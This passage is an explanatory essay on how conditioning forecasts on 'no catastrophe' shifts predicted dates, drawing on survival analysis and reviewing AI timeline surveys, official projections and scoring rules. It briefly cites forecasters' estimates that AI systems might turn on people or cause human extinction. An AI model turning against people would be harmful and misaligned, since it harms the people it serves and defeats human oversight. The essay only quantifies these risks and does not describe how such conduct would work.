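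This procedure gives Alice her original 50 years. If neither AGI nor a war has happened by year 40, she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the remaining 60 years, whether or not a war interrupted an earlier draw. In general, let *h*(*t*) be the rate at which the event happens at time *t*, given that neither it nor the catastrophe has happened before. Under the procedure, the chance that the event has not happened by time *t* is e raised to minus the integral of *h* up to *t*. The catastrophe affects this chance only by helping to determine which futures are used to calculate *h*(*t*).

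A commenter suggested giving the futures different weights instead of redrawing them. This also works if each future's weight is 1 divided by the chance that no war had come by the time AGI arrived. The comment mistakenly uses the chance that a war had come. For Alice, the chance of no war by year 80 is 20%, so each future with AGI in year 80 counts five times.

Garrabrant asked readers to suggest a name for his procedure. Medical statisticians have used an equivalent one for decades. In a trial, some patients are still alive when the study ends or when they leave it, so investigators know only that these patients lived past a certain time. Statisticians call such observations *censored*. In *The Two Sample Problem with Censored Data*, Efron (1967) gives every patient an equal share of the probability. He then works forward in time, dividing each censored patient's share equally among all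 the patients with later times. Statisticians now call this *redistribution to the right*.

The same can be done with a forecaster's simulated futures. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance.

| Year | What happens first | All futures | Conditioned on no catastrophe first | After redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Event | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 20 | Catastrophe | 20% | none | none |
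| 30 | Event | 20% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 40 | Catastrophe | 20% | none | none |
| 50 | Event | 20% | 33.3% | 53.3% |

The 20% from the catastrophe in year 20 is split equally among the three later futures, which raises each to 26.7%. The 26.7% from the catastrophe in year 40 then all goes to year 50. The median after redistribution is year 50, compared with year 30 in the conditioned column. Conditioning also moves the catastrophes' probability to the other futures, but some of it goes to year 10, which came before either catastrophe.

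Efron proved that his method gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard survival curve in medicine. If the last observation is censored, no later patient can take its share, so his method treats that patient as having died then. A forecaster whose latest simulated futures all end in catastrophe has the same problem, and would have to make up a date for the event.

### Actual risk and hypothetical risk in medicine

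Doctors also have to distinguish what will happen from what would happen if nothing else intervened. *Cancer outcomes research*, an article on measuring the burden of cancer, gives the example of the proportion of women who will be diagnosed with breast cancer before the age of 75. The real-world proportion, which corresponds to the unconditional forecast, accounts for women who die of something else first. The hypothetical proportion, which corresponds to the catastrophe-removed forecast, is calculated as if nobody could die of anything else before 75.

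Confusing the unconditional forecast with the catastrophe-removed one leads to errors in published research. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes studies of how many patients stop taking a drug because of side effects. If researchers count patients who stop earlier because the drug isn't working as censored, the Kaplan–Meier method treats them as though they could still stop because of side effects, and it overstates how many do. With yearly rates of 2% for the event and 1% for catastrophe, the chance of the event within 30 years is 40% in the unconditional forecast and 45% in the catastrophe-removed one. It is 59% in the conditioned forecast, which would overstate the actual chance by much more.

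People can also misread the unconditional forecast. According to *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, the patients who have not had the event include those who had the competing event first. In the same example, 60% of futures have no event within 30 years. In about two thirds of those, the event can still happen later, but in the other third the catastrophe has already made it impossible.

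Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define two kinds of risk by imagining interventions. Their example is a trial that assigned men with prostate cancer to oestrogen therapy or a placebo. The *net risk* is the risk of dying from prostate cancer if researchers could eliminate deaths from other causes, such as heart disease. The *crude risk* is the risk without eliminating them. If a treatment caused fatal heart attacks and had no effect on the cancer, fewer men would live long enough to die of the cancer. The treatment would therefore lower the crude risk and look protective, while the net risk would stay the same.

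A higher risk of nuclear war also lowers the unconditional chance of AI by any given date, even if research hasn't slowed down.

Young and colleagues list two risks and three *hazards* (rates at a given moment), but none of them is the conditioned forecast. The closest is the hazard among patients who have had neither event so far, which is the *h*(*t*) in Garrabrant's procedure. The conditioned forecast instead selects futures by how they turn out, which is like selecting only the patients who will never die of heart disease. A doctor can tell which patients are alive today, but can't yet identify that group.

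### When the event and the catastrophe share a cause

A commenter on Garrabrant's post doubts that the two dates are independent, as we have assumed so far. Climate change could contribute to a drought and then a war, which would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. But war also drives research (the early computer ENIAC calculated artillery tables), so the same war could bring AI sooner. Another commenter points out that such links make it unclear what Garrabrant's procedure measures, and thinks it simpler to ask Alice what she would predict if the other dangers were gone.

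That question has an answer, but no record of what happened could confirm it. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved this for animals exposed to several causes of death. Even if researchers know exactly how many animals die of each cause at each age, a model with independent causes can always reproduce those figures perfectly, and so can infinitely many models with dependent causes. These models disagree about how long the animals would live if only one cause existed.

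In one of Tsiatis's examples, animals can die from either of two causes. The chance that an animal would outlive age *x* if only the first cause existed, and age *y* if only the second did, is exp(−0.1*x* − 0.2*y* − 0.02*xy*). The last term means that animals that would survive one cause for a long time tend to be vulnerable to the other. With only the first cause, the median age at death would be 6.9. A researcher who assumed the two causes were independent would calculate 4.7, even from perfect data, and Garrabrant's procedure would give the same wrong answer.

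The possible error can be large. Return to the event with a 2% yearly rate and the catastrophe with a 1% rate, and imagine three forecasters who agree about the chance of each coming first in every year:

- Ann thinks the two are independent, so her catastrophe-removed median is 34.7 years.
- Ben thinks the catastrophe happens only when the event is about to, perhaps because a rival attacks to prevent it. Without the catastrophe, the event would follow almost at once, and his median is 23.1 years.
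- Cara thinks the catastrophe happens only in futures where the event would never have come anyway. Removing it changes nothing, so her median is the unconditional one, 46.2 years.

Ben and Cara mark the two ends of the possible range. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson's study of machines that can fail in two ways, credits Peterson with working out such limits.

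Medical researchers can sometimes narrow the range. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, in certain models, measured differences between individuals can restore a single answer. But this method needs data on many individuals, and a forecaster of AI has only one history. A date forecast with catastrophe removed therefore depends on causal assumptions, which the forecaster should state.

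The story should include how the catastrophe was prevented. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* describes a heavy smoker who gets lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If he had never smoked, he would probably have avoided the cancer and had a lower risk of heart disease. If a drug had cured his cancer, he would still have had a smoker's risk of heart disease. "Without the lung cancer" could describe either case. Similarly, a world that avoids nuclear war because the great powers have made peace may have less military spending on AI than one that avoids it by luck.

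These problems weaken the case for Garrabrant's question as a general replacement for the usual one. Commenting on *Announcement* (cousin_it, 2018), a post about a prize Garrabrant's essay was entered for, the reader ESRogs agreed that being more specific about timelines often helps but was not persuaded that Garrabrant's question was the one to ask. Garrabrant's criticism of the usual question still holds, because conditioning moves Alice's date even when there are no shared causes.

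### When a delay becomes a catastrophe

Another commenter on the post found a problem that does not depend on shared causes. Suppose someone expects the first human to set foot on another planet in 50 years if all goes well, but thinks that an economic collapse or a pandemic might delay it. A worse disaster makes the expected date later, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The condition then excludes it, and the expected date suddenly becomes earlier.

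If the disaster has a 40% chance of happening and would cause a 20-year delay, the average date is 58 years away. A 100-year delay makes it 90 years, and a 300-year delay makes it 170. If the forecaster counts a disaster this bad as a catastrophe, the conditioned date drops to 50 years. The commenter notes that in a more realistic model the date would come back down gradually instead of jumping.

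The catastrophe-removed forecast has the same fault, because removing the disaster also leaves only the futures that reach the planet in 50 years. The unconditional forecast avoids it. The chance of a landing within 200 years is 100% if the disaster causes a 100-year delay, and 60% if it causes a 300-year delay or prevents the landing forever. Anyone who excludes catastrophes therefore has to say what separates a long delay from a catastrophe. This can be hard, as when one forecaster thought the dictatorship Greaves describes was almost permanent and another thought it was escapable.

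### When the event causes the catastrophe

In all the examples with independent dates, conditioning made the event earlier. It can have the opposite effect if the event is itself dangerous.

Suppose early AI and late AI are equally likely. Early AI has a 40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, perhaps because researchers have had less time to make it safe, and late AI has a 10% chance. The probability of early AI without a catastrophe is then 30% (0.5 × 0.6), and the probability of late AI without one is 45% (0.5 × 0.9). Among the 75% of futures without a catastrophe, early AI's share is 40% (30/75), down from 50%. If the risks were swapped, its share would rise to 60%.

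The condition is that no catastrophe happens at all, before or after the AI arrives. If it ruled out only catastrophes before the AI, every future would qualify and the probability of early AI would stay at 50%. The probability would also stay at 50% in a forecast that removed catastrophe by treating AI as harmless, since that would not change when AI arrived. The shift to 40% matters to anyone who checks the forecast afterwards, because only people in surviving futures can check it.

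If the same cause speeds up AI and makes catastrophe more likely, the condition can make the date later, even when it covers only catastrophes that come before AI. Suppose an arms race and a calm world are equally likely. In an arms race, AI would take 10 years, with a 50% chance that a war comes first. In a calm world, AI would take 40 years, with a 10% chance that a war comes first. Among the futures that reach AI, the early date has a probability of 25/70, or 36%, down from 50% before conditioning.

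Conditioning on no catastrophe can move the forecast date either way, depending on what causes what. To find the direction, a forecaster can ask how likely the condition is to hold for each possible date of the event. Conditioning moves the forecast date earlier if the condition is less likely to hold for later dates, as with Alice, and later if it is more likely to hold for later dates, as with dangerous early AI.

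### No catastrophe first, or none by 2100?

A forecaster might also assume that no catastrophe happens before a fixed year, such as 2100. This condition rules out catastrophes both before and after the event, so the forecast date depends partly on how the event changes the risk of catastrophe.

In this example, 2100 is 74 years away. AI again arrives at a rate of 2% a year, and other catastrophes occur at a rate of 1% a year until it does. AI might then cut the catastrophe rate to zero, leave it at 1% or raise it to 3% a year.

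| Yearly danger after AI arrives | Median for AI, given no catastrophe before it | Median for AI, given no catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 23 years | 35 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 62 years |

The middle column is the same in every row because it excludes everything that happens after the AI arrives. In the last column, the median in the first row is slightly later than 23 years because the surviving futures now include some that reach 2100 with neither AI nor a catastrophe. In the second row, AI doesn't change the danger, so learning that the world survived gives no information about when AI came, and the median is the same as in the catastrophe-removed forecast.

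In the third row, the annual risk of catastrophe is 1% before AI arrives and 3% afterwards, so conditioning on survival to 2100 raises the probability of later arrival dates relative to earlier ones. Without that condition, later dates would be less likely. The two effects cancel exactly, so AI is equally likely to arrive in any year up to 2100. In 40% of the surviving futures, AI has not arrived by then.

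The deadline can matter as much as the condition. If the forecaster in the third row instead assumed no catastrophe by 2200, her median for AI would move from 62 years to 112, even though her beliefs about AI and its dangers stayed the same.

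## Which published forecasts carry such a condition, and how much does it matter?

Surveys of AI researchers, the AI Futures Project's forecast dates, and official projections of population, income and debt all exclude some futures. Few of them use the words "conditional on no catastrophe". The condition may be an instruction to survey respondents, a few words in brackets after a date, or an omission from a model, and people who repeat the figure often leave out the condition.

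### What AI surveys ask respondents to assume

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013 and first published in 2016. They asked AI researchers by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

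About 4% of respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, and about 16% said it would never reach 90%. Since they were assuming that science carried on undisturbed, these answers show doubts about the technology rather than fears of a war or a pandemic. The instruction is useful mainly because it separates the two.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used the same instruction when it began its own surveys. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) set a harder target, unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the group's 2023 survey, the combined answers gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the results, puts "if science continues undisrupted" before these figures, so the condition appears in the most widely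 read part of the paper.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, summarises the same survey as finding a 50% probability by 2047 but leaves out the condition.

Respondents probably gave something close to a catastrophe-removed forecast. The instruction was to imagine that science continues, and most people would then estimate how long the research would take. A few may have given a conditioned forecast by moving their answers earlier, like the pedantic respondents in the discussion of Garrabrant's essay.

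The difference is small unless disruption is quite likely. Suppose the 2047 date, 24 years after the survey, is a catastrophe-removed median. Suppose also that a disruption that would permanently end AI research has a constant yearly rate and is independent of AI progress. If that rate is 0.1%, the unconditional chance by 2047 is between 49% and 50%, whatever the shape of the distribution. If it is 1%, the chance is between 39% and 50%. If AI also arrives at a constant rate, a respondent giving a conditioned median would have answered 2046 with a 0.1% disruption rate and 2041 with a 1% rate.

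These figures cover only permanent disruptions. The instruction also excludes a war or depression that sets research back by ten years, which is much more likely than one that ends it. The instruction may not exclude a government ban on large training runs, because a respondent who wanted a ban might not call the disruption "negative". That ambiguity probably made little difference in 2012, when few people expected such a ban, but it could change the answers now.

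Other features of the surveys matter more than the condition. The 2023 survey also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the combined answers reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076 in three years. Permanent disruption would need to be very likely to move the date by as much.

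Some of the surveys' questions about harm set a different condition, that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and ask how good or bad its long-run effects will be. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. A respondent who gave that answer but thought such machines had only an 80% chance of ever existing would put the unconditional chance of this outcome at 4%. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years, without asking respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Readers who combine answers to these questions with the 2047 date are mixing forecasts about different sets of futures.

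### A median of 2050, if it happens by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In April and May 2026 it asked the panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year they expected this to happen, assuming that it did.

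The definition required a commercially available system to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Given agreement, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

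In the heading above these results, the Forecasting Research Institute says that most experts think AGI will come this century, then gives 2050 as the median. A reader could easily take this to mean that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050, because the condition is in the text below the heading.

Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives the unconditional one:

| By | Given agreement before 2100 | Unconditional |
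|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, the unconditional median is around 2057. The same adjustment lowers the superforecasters' chance by 2047 to 40%.

This is a conditioned forecast in the strict sense, because it selects futures by how they turn out. But the 20% it removes covers more than catastrophe. It includes futures in which AGI arrives after 2100, costs too much to meet the definition, or exists without most of the panel agreeing that it does. It also includes futures in which a treaty stops AI research, or an AI kills everyone before the panel can vote.

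A forecaster could give answers close to the panel's without allowing for any catastrophe. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 2.2% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, and that nothing can prevent it, so she is certain it will eventually come. She would put the chance of arrival by 2100 at 81%. Given arrival by then, her median would be 2049, with a 25% chance by 2036 and a 75% chance by 2068. Her unconditional median would be 2057, so the cut-off at 2100 alone makes her median eight years earlier.

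A reader can't use the institute's other surveys to work out how much of the 20% is catastrophe, either. In the next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by the end of 2050. But the harm only had to cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and an event of that size is far too small to stop anyone from building AGI.

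### Why the panel's medians do not quite multiply

The 40% for 2050 is an approximation, because the median chance of AGI and the median year may come from different people. Suppose three experts give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, they give chances of 30%, 50% and 90%, not necessarily in the same order, that it will agree by 2050. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%.

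If the expert who said 60% also said 50%, the one who said 80% also said 30%, and the one who said 95% also said 90%, their unconditional chances for 2050 are 30%, 24% and 86%, with a median of 30%. If the pairs are instead 60% with 30%, 80% with 90%, and 95% with 50%, the median is 48%, even though the published medians are the same. To get the right figure, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers before taking the median.

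The 2016 AI Impacts survey shows the same problem in real answers. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians for the five outcomes were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to only 80%. Medians taken separately for each outcome don't have to add up to 100% or form a distribution that any one person believes.

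A median forecast also hides disagreement between panellists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. If the same were true of AGI, and the range from 2039 to 2065 described a typical panellist, including the disagreement would double the variance and make the distribution about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of two). Its middle half would then cover about 37 years instead of 26.

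### What "as fast as technically feasible" leaves out

The AI Futures Project used a different condition in its August 2026 update. Lifland and colleagues said that their forecasts were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which they said ruled out, for example, government intervention to slow AI.

They also admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as regulation, but the team had not thought much about the question, and some members had explicitly assumed that no such slowdown would happen. Two forecasters' earlier dates may therefore have differed partly because they were forecasting different things, as with the Alices who answered 50 and 29.3 years. The team chose the new condition because they thought it would make the forecast more informative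 than trying to allow for slowdowns of various sizes.

The August forecasts for an automated coder, the system for which an AI company would give up its human software engineers, all have this condition. Lifland and colleagues gave three points of each author's distribution:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
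| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance by January 2027, but their 90% dates are almost twenty years apart, and Lifland's 90% date is forty years after Kokotajlo's. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so their long tails reflect doubts about the technology and about the model. Allowing for a slowdown would lengthen the tails.

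In the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This excludes a treaty or a long industry-wide pause. It does not obviously exclude an accidental delay, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, though the August wording may. "Substantial" is also vague. OpenAI announced pauses in some of its training in August and September 2026, and a pause of a few weeks at one company would hardly affect the forecast, while six months without large training runs anywhere clearly would.

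Both forecasts estimate how AI would progress if nobody tried to slow it. They were not made by simulating futures and discarding those with a slowdown, so they are closer to a catastrophe-removed forecast than to a conditioned one, with a slowdown in place of the catastrophe.

The condition is easily dropped here too. The November post states it in the main sentence of its summary but omits it from its title, which says that it looks as if the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. Kokotajlo's own announcement, quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*, repeats the title almost word for word and also omits the condition. Mowshowitz adds in the same post that the timelines get longer if companies or governments act together to pace or pause AI.

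### How likely do the authors think a slowdown is?

The same team, the AI Futures Project, has described a future in which its condition fails. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The team calls this "Plan A" because they recommend it rather than predict it. Thomas Larsen, a member of the team, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

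The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the page for a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. That estimate may change, since Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's summary of another interview.

A reader can't simply multiply the November forecast by this figure. In the scenario, the president faces the decision in 2028 or 2029, too late to affect 2027. But Plan A is only one way to slow AI. Kokotajlo also describes a complete shutdown, and a plan in which the United States gives up part of its lead over China to make AI safer, which could delay AI by no more than a few months.

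The missing number is the chance of a slowdown large and early enough to stop the event by the forecast date. The authors' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If a slowdown had a 10% chance of preventing it, regardless of the speed of technical progress, the range would fall to about 32–59%. With a 30% chance, the range would be about 25–46%, and every author's estimate would be below 50%.

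Whether a slowdown happens may also depend on how fast AI is progressing. Governments are more likely to act if AI systems are visibly getting dangerous, so slowdowns may be most common in the futures where AI would otherwise have come soonest. In that case, the calculation above removes too little probability from the early dates. The forecasters are trying to create this link. They say a pause is urgent if the 2027 date is right, so they want readers to respond to the forecast by making its condition false.

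Excluding futures with a catastrophe can put more weight on late dates, whereas excluding futures with a slowdown removes many of those dates. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, and thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on people under current conditions. If a slowdown has a 20% chance, and the chance of catastrophe is 15% with one and 60% without, then a slowdown occurs in 35% of the futures without a catastrophe (0.17 out of 0.49), up from 20% of all futures.

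### Population, income and debt

Official projections usually extend further into the future than AI forecasts, and their exclusion of catastrophes is harder to see because it is part of the method.

The United Nations simulates many possible futures for each country's population, based largely on how fertility and life expectancy have changed since 1950. Its 2022 projections gave a median of 10.4 billion people in 2100, with a 95% interval from 8.9 to 12.4 billion. The 2024 edition lowered the median to 10.2 billion. This method gives almost no weight to a disaster much worse than any since 1950, or to a technology that ends ageing.

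If extinction has a 5% chance by 2100, including it lowers the median of the 2022 projections by less than 0.1 billion, because the 50th percentile of all futures is the 47th percentile of those in which people survive. The mean falls by 5%, or about half a billion. But the bottom of the 95% interval drops from 8.9 billion to zero, because the interval leaves out only the lowest 2.5% of outcomes. The median is therefore fairly safe to use without considering extinction, but the interval depends heavily on whether extinction is included.

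Economists who study climate policy need projections that go even further, because carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in 2300. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, published projections of population, income and emissions up to that year, which the US Environmental Protection Agency later used to estimate the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide. For income, the institute combined a statistical model with a survey of ten economists, who gave their 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for growth. The resulting ranges can account for a long depression or an AI boom if the economists considered those possibilities, but they exclude extinction because every simulated future includes people with incomes.

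The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, accounted for extinction separately from its projections of income and population. It gave later years less weight to allow for a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would not survive. That amounts to about 10% over a century, and it gives a loss in 2300 about three quarters of the weight of the same loss today. A reader who thinks 0.1% is too low can change it without redoing the projections.

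The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects federal spending, revenue and debt on the assumption that current laws generally stay the same. It aims for its economic projections to fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Such projections can include a modest effect of AI on productivity, but a small chance of explosive growth or collapse would barely move the middle of the range.

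In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart that includes human extinction, which these projections leave out. The bank's economists Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr drew four paths for income per person. One continues the past trend, one adds a modest boost from AI, one shows AI bringing extreme abundance, and one shows AI causing human extinction, with income falling to zero. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. The chart gives no probabilities, so it is a set of scenarios rather than a forecast.

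The next table brings the forecasts together. Where the unconditional figure depends on an assumed probability, the last column gives the assumption.

| Forecast | What it sets aside | Where the condition appears | Published figure | Unconditional figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Major disruption of science | Instruction to respondents | 50% by 2040 | Lower chance by 2040, amount unknown |
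| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Major disruption of science | Instruction and abstract | 50% by 2047 | 39–50% by 2047, if permanent disruption has a 1% yearly rate |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No agreed AGI before 2100 | Text, but not fully in the heading | Median 2050 | Median about 2057 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Substantial deliberate slowdown | Summary, but not the title | 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 | 32–59%, if a slowdown has a 10% chance of preventing it |
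| United Nations, 2022 | Disasters and technologies far outside the record since 1950 | Method | 8.9–12.4 billion people in 2100 | Zero to about 12.4 billion, if extinction has a 5% chance |
| Resources for the Future | Extinction | Method | Ranges to 2300 | Depends on the chance of extinction |
| CBO | Changes in the law | Stated rule for the baseline | One central path | Depends on what Congress does |

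### Is an ordinary baseline neutral?

Official forecasters have good reasons to leave some futures out, one of which is to keep successive editions of a projection comparable. If one edition included a 5% chance of nuclear war and the next included 8%, the projected population would be lower in the second even if nothing had changed in births or deaths. Leaving such judgements out lets a demographer see how new fertility data have changed the projection.

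Another is neutrality about policy. The CBO's main job is to tell Congress what a bill would cost compared with doing nothing. If the CBO's baseline included a tax cut that the agency expected Congress to pass, the bill making that cut would appear to cost nothing. An agency that predicted elections and votes would also struggle to stay out of politics.

The 2017 US tax cuts show both the strength of this argument and its limits. Many of the cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. The CBO's baseline assumed that they would, though many people expected Congress to extend them, as it did in July 2025. Anyone who treated the baseline as a prediction of the debt would have been misled, as readers of the Bank of England's forecast were when it assumed that a job-support scheme would end. But in May 2024 the CBO had also published an estimate that extending the cuts would cost about $4.6 trillion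 over ten years, including interest, so readers who expected an extension could add that figure to the baseline.

Staying neutral about policy does not justify leaving transformative AI or a pandemic out of a forecast. Congress can decide whether a tax cut expires, but the law does not fix productivity growth at its usual rate. A projection of ordinary growth for thirty years assumes that AI will not change growth very much. That may be the best single guess, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 has no reason to regard it as neutral.

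Leaving out extreme outcomes in both directions can change the mean even when it doesn't change the median. Suppose extinction has a 5% chance by 2050, and AI has a 5% chance of making total income ten times what it would otherwise have been. The other 90% of futures follow the ordinary path, with some spread on either side. The median is on the ordinary path because the two extremes are equally likely, but the mean is 40% above it (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.4). A CBO-style projection that leaves out both extremes could therefore be right about the median and far too low as an estimate of the mean.

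For AI, the CBO could use the method it used for the tax cuts. It could keep the ordinary baseline, so that bills can still be compared, and publish alongside it an estimate of how rapid automation would change tax revenue, spending and interest rates. Readers would still have to judge how likely rapid automation is, but they would no longer have to guess its effect on the debt.

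## How can these forecasts be scored?

People evaluate a probability forecast with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe.

Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster thinks a machine has a 70% chance of going on sale this year, and her penalty is the gap between her report and the outcome, counted as 1 if the machine goes on sale and 0 if it doesn't. If she reports *q*, she expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q*, or 0.7 − 0.4*q*. This falls as *q* rises, so her best report is 100%. Squaring the gap fixes the problem, because 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² is smallest when *q* is 0.7.

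Three proper rules are in common use:

- The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.
- The *quadratic score*, or Brier score, adds up the squared gaps for all the possible outcomes.
- The *continuous ranked probability score* is for dates and other ordered quantities. At each date it takes the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by then, squares the gap between that and the truth (0 before the event, 1 afterwards), and adds up the results.

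The first example in this story of machines had a forecaster who gave year 2 a 25% chance, and a rival who would also have named year 2 but gave it 95%. Suppose the rival spreads the other 5% evenly over the five remaining outcomes. If the first forecaster's probabilities are correct, the two can expect these penalties:

| Rule | 25% on year 2 | 95% on year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.74 | 3.47 |
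| Quadratic | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Ranked probability, years 1 to 5 | 0.94 | 1.61 |

On average, all three rules give the better forecaster a better score than the rival, even though their single-year forecasts were identical. But if the machine goes on sale in year 2, the rival scores better, with a logarithmic penalty of 0.05 compared with 1.39 for the better forecaster.

For dates, the third rule, the ranked probability score, has two advantages. It gives credit for being close, while the other two rules treat a forecast that was one year out the same as one that was fifty years out. It can also handle "never" without anyone having to turn it into a number. If the organisers stop counting at the end of year 5, a machine that never goes on sale counts as "not yet" in all five years.

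### Which single number gets the best score?

When a forecaster has to give one number, her best answer depends on the penalty. With squared error, the expected penalty equals the variance of the distribution plus the squared distance between her answer and the mean, so she should give the mean. With absolute error, raising her answer slightly brings it closer to every higher outcome and further from every lower one. This reduces the expected penalty as long as more than half the probability is above her answer, so she should give the median. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one (*zero-one loss*), the expected penalty is 1 minus the probability of the outcome she names, so she should name the most likely outcome, which is the mode.

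People who ignore this can rank forecasters badly. Gneiting simulated three forecasters making 100,000 daily forecasts of his volatile asset price. A statistician knew how the price was generated and always gave its true mean. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won easily on squared error, but the pessimist beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist won when Gneiting divided each error by the forecast. A forecaster who knew what the statistician knew but gave the median would have had the lowest absolute error, 0.86.

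In three surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, 44–52% of respondents used the percentage error, which is the error divided by the actual value. In his simulation of daily prices, the best forecast under this rule is as close to zero as possible, because errors count for much more on days when the price is tiny. He concludes that anyone who asks for a single number must either reveal the scoring rule in advance or say which summary of the distribution they want.

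The same applies to forecasts of a single year. A critic who measures how many years a forecast missed by is using absolute error, which favours forecasters who gave their medians. A forecaster who gave the most likely year, as asked, answered a different question. Under zero-one loss, which counts only whether the year was right, Kokotajlo's choice of 2028 in January 2026 was the best answer given his beliefs, though he would have put the chance of it being wrong at 83% or more.

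### Why is the mode so hard to score?

Zero-one loss works for a list of categories, such as calendar years, but not for an exact date on a continuous scale. Each moment on that scale has zero probability, so every answer is wrong.

No other rule solves this. A summary of a distribution is *elicitable* if some scoring rule makes it the forecaster's single best answer. The statistician Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode of a continuous quantity is not elicitable if the distribution can have any shape. His proof used distributions with a tall, extremely thin spike. The mode is at the peak of the spike, but the spike can contain so little probability that a long series of outcomes would never land near it.

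Most real distributions don't have such spikes, but the mode can't be scored for smooth curves with a single peak either, as *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) showed. Suppose a distribution is almost flat over ten years, with a barely visible peak in March 2030. A rule that rewarded the mode would have to give "March 2030" a better expected score than "June 2033". If the tiny peak were in June 2033 instead, "June 2033" would have to get the better expected score. But as both peaks shrink, the two distributions approach the same flat one, so under that flat distribution the two answers must have equal expected scores. The same argument works for flat distributions of any length that include both dates. With a few more steps, it follows that the score can't depend on the forecaster's answer.

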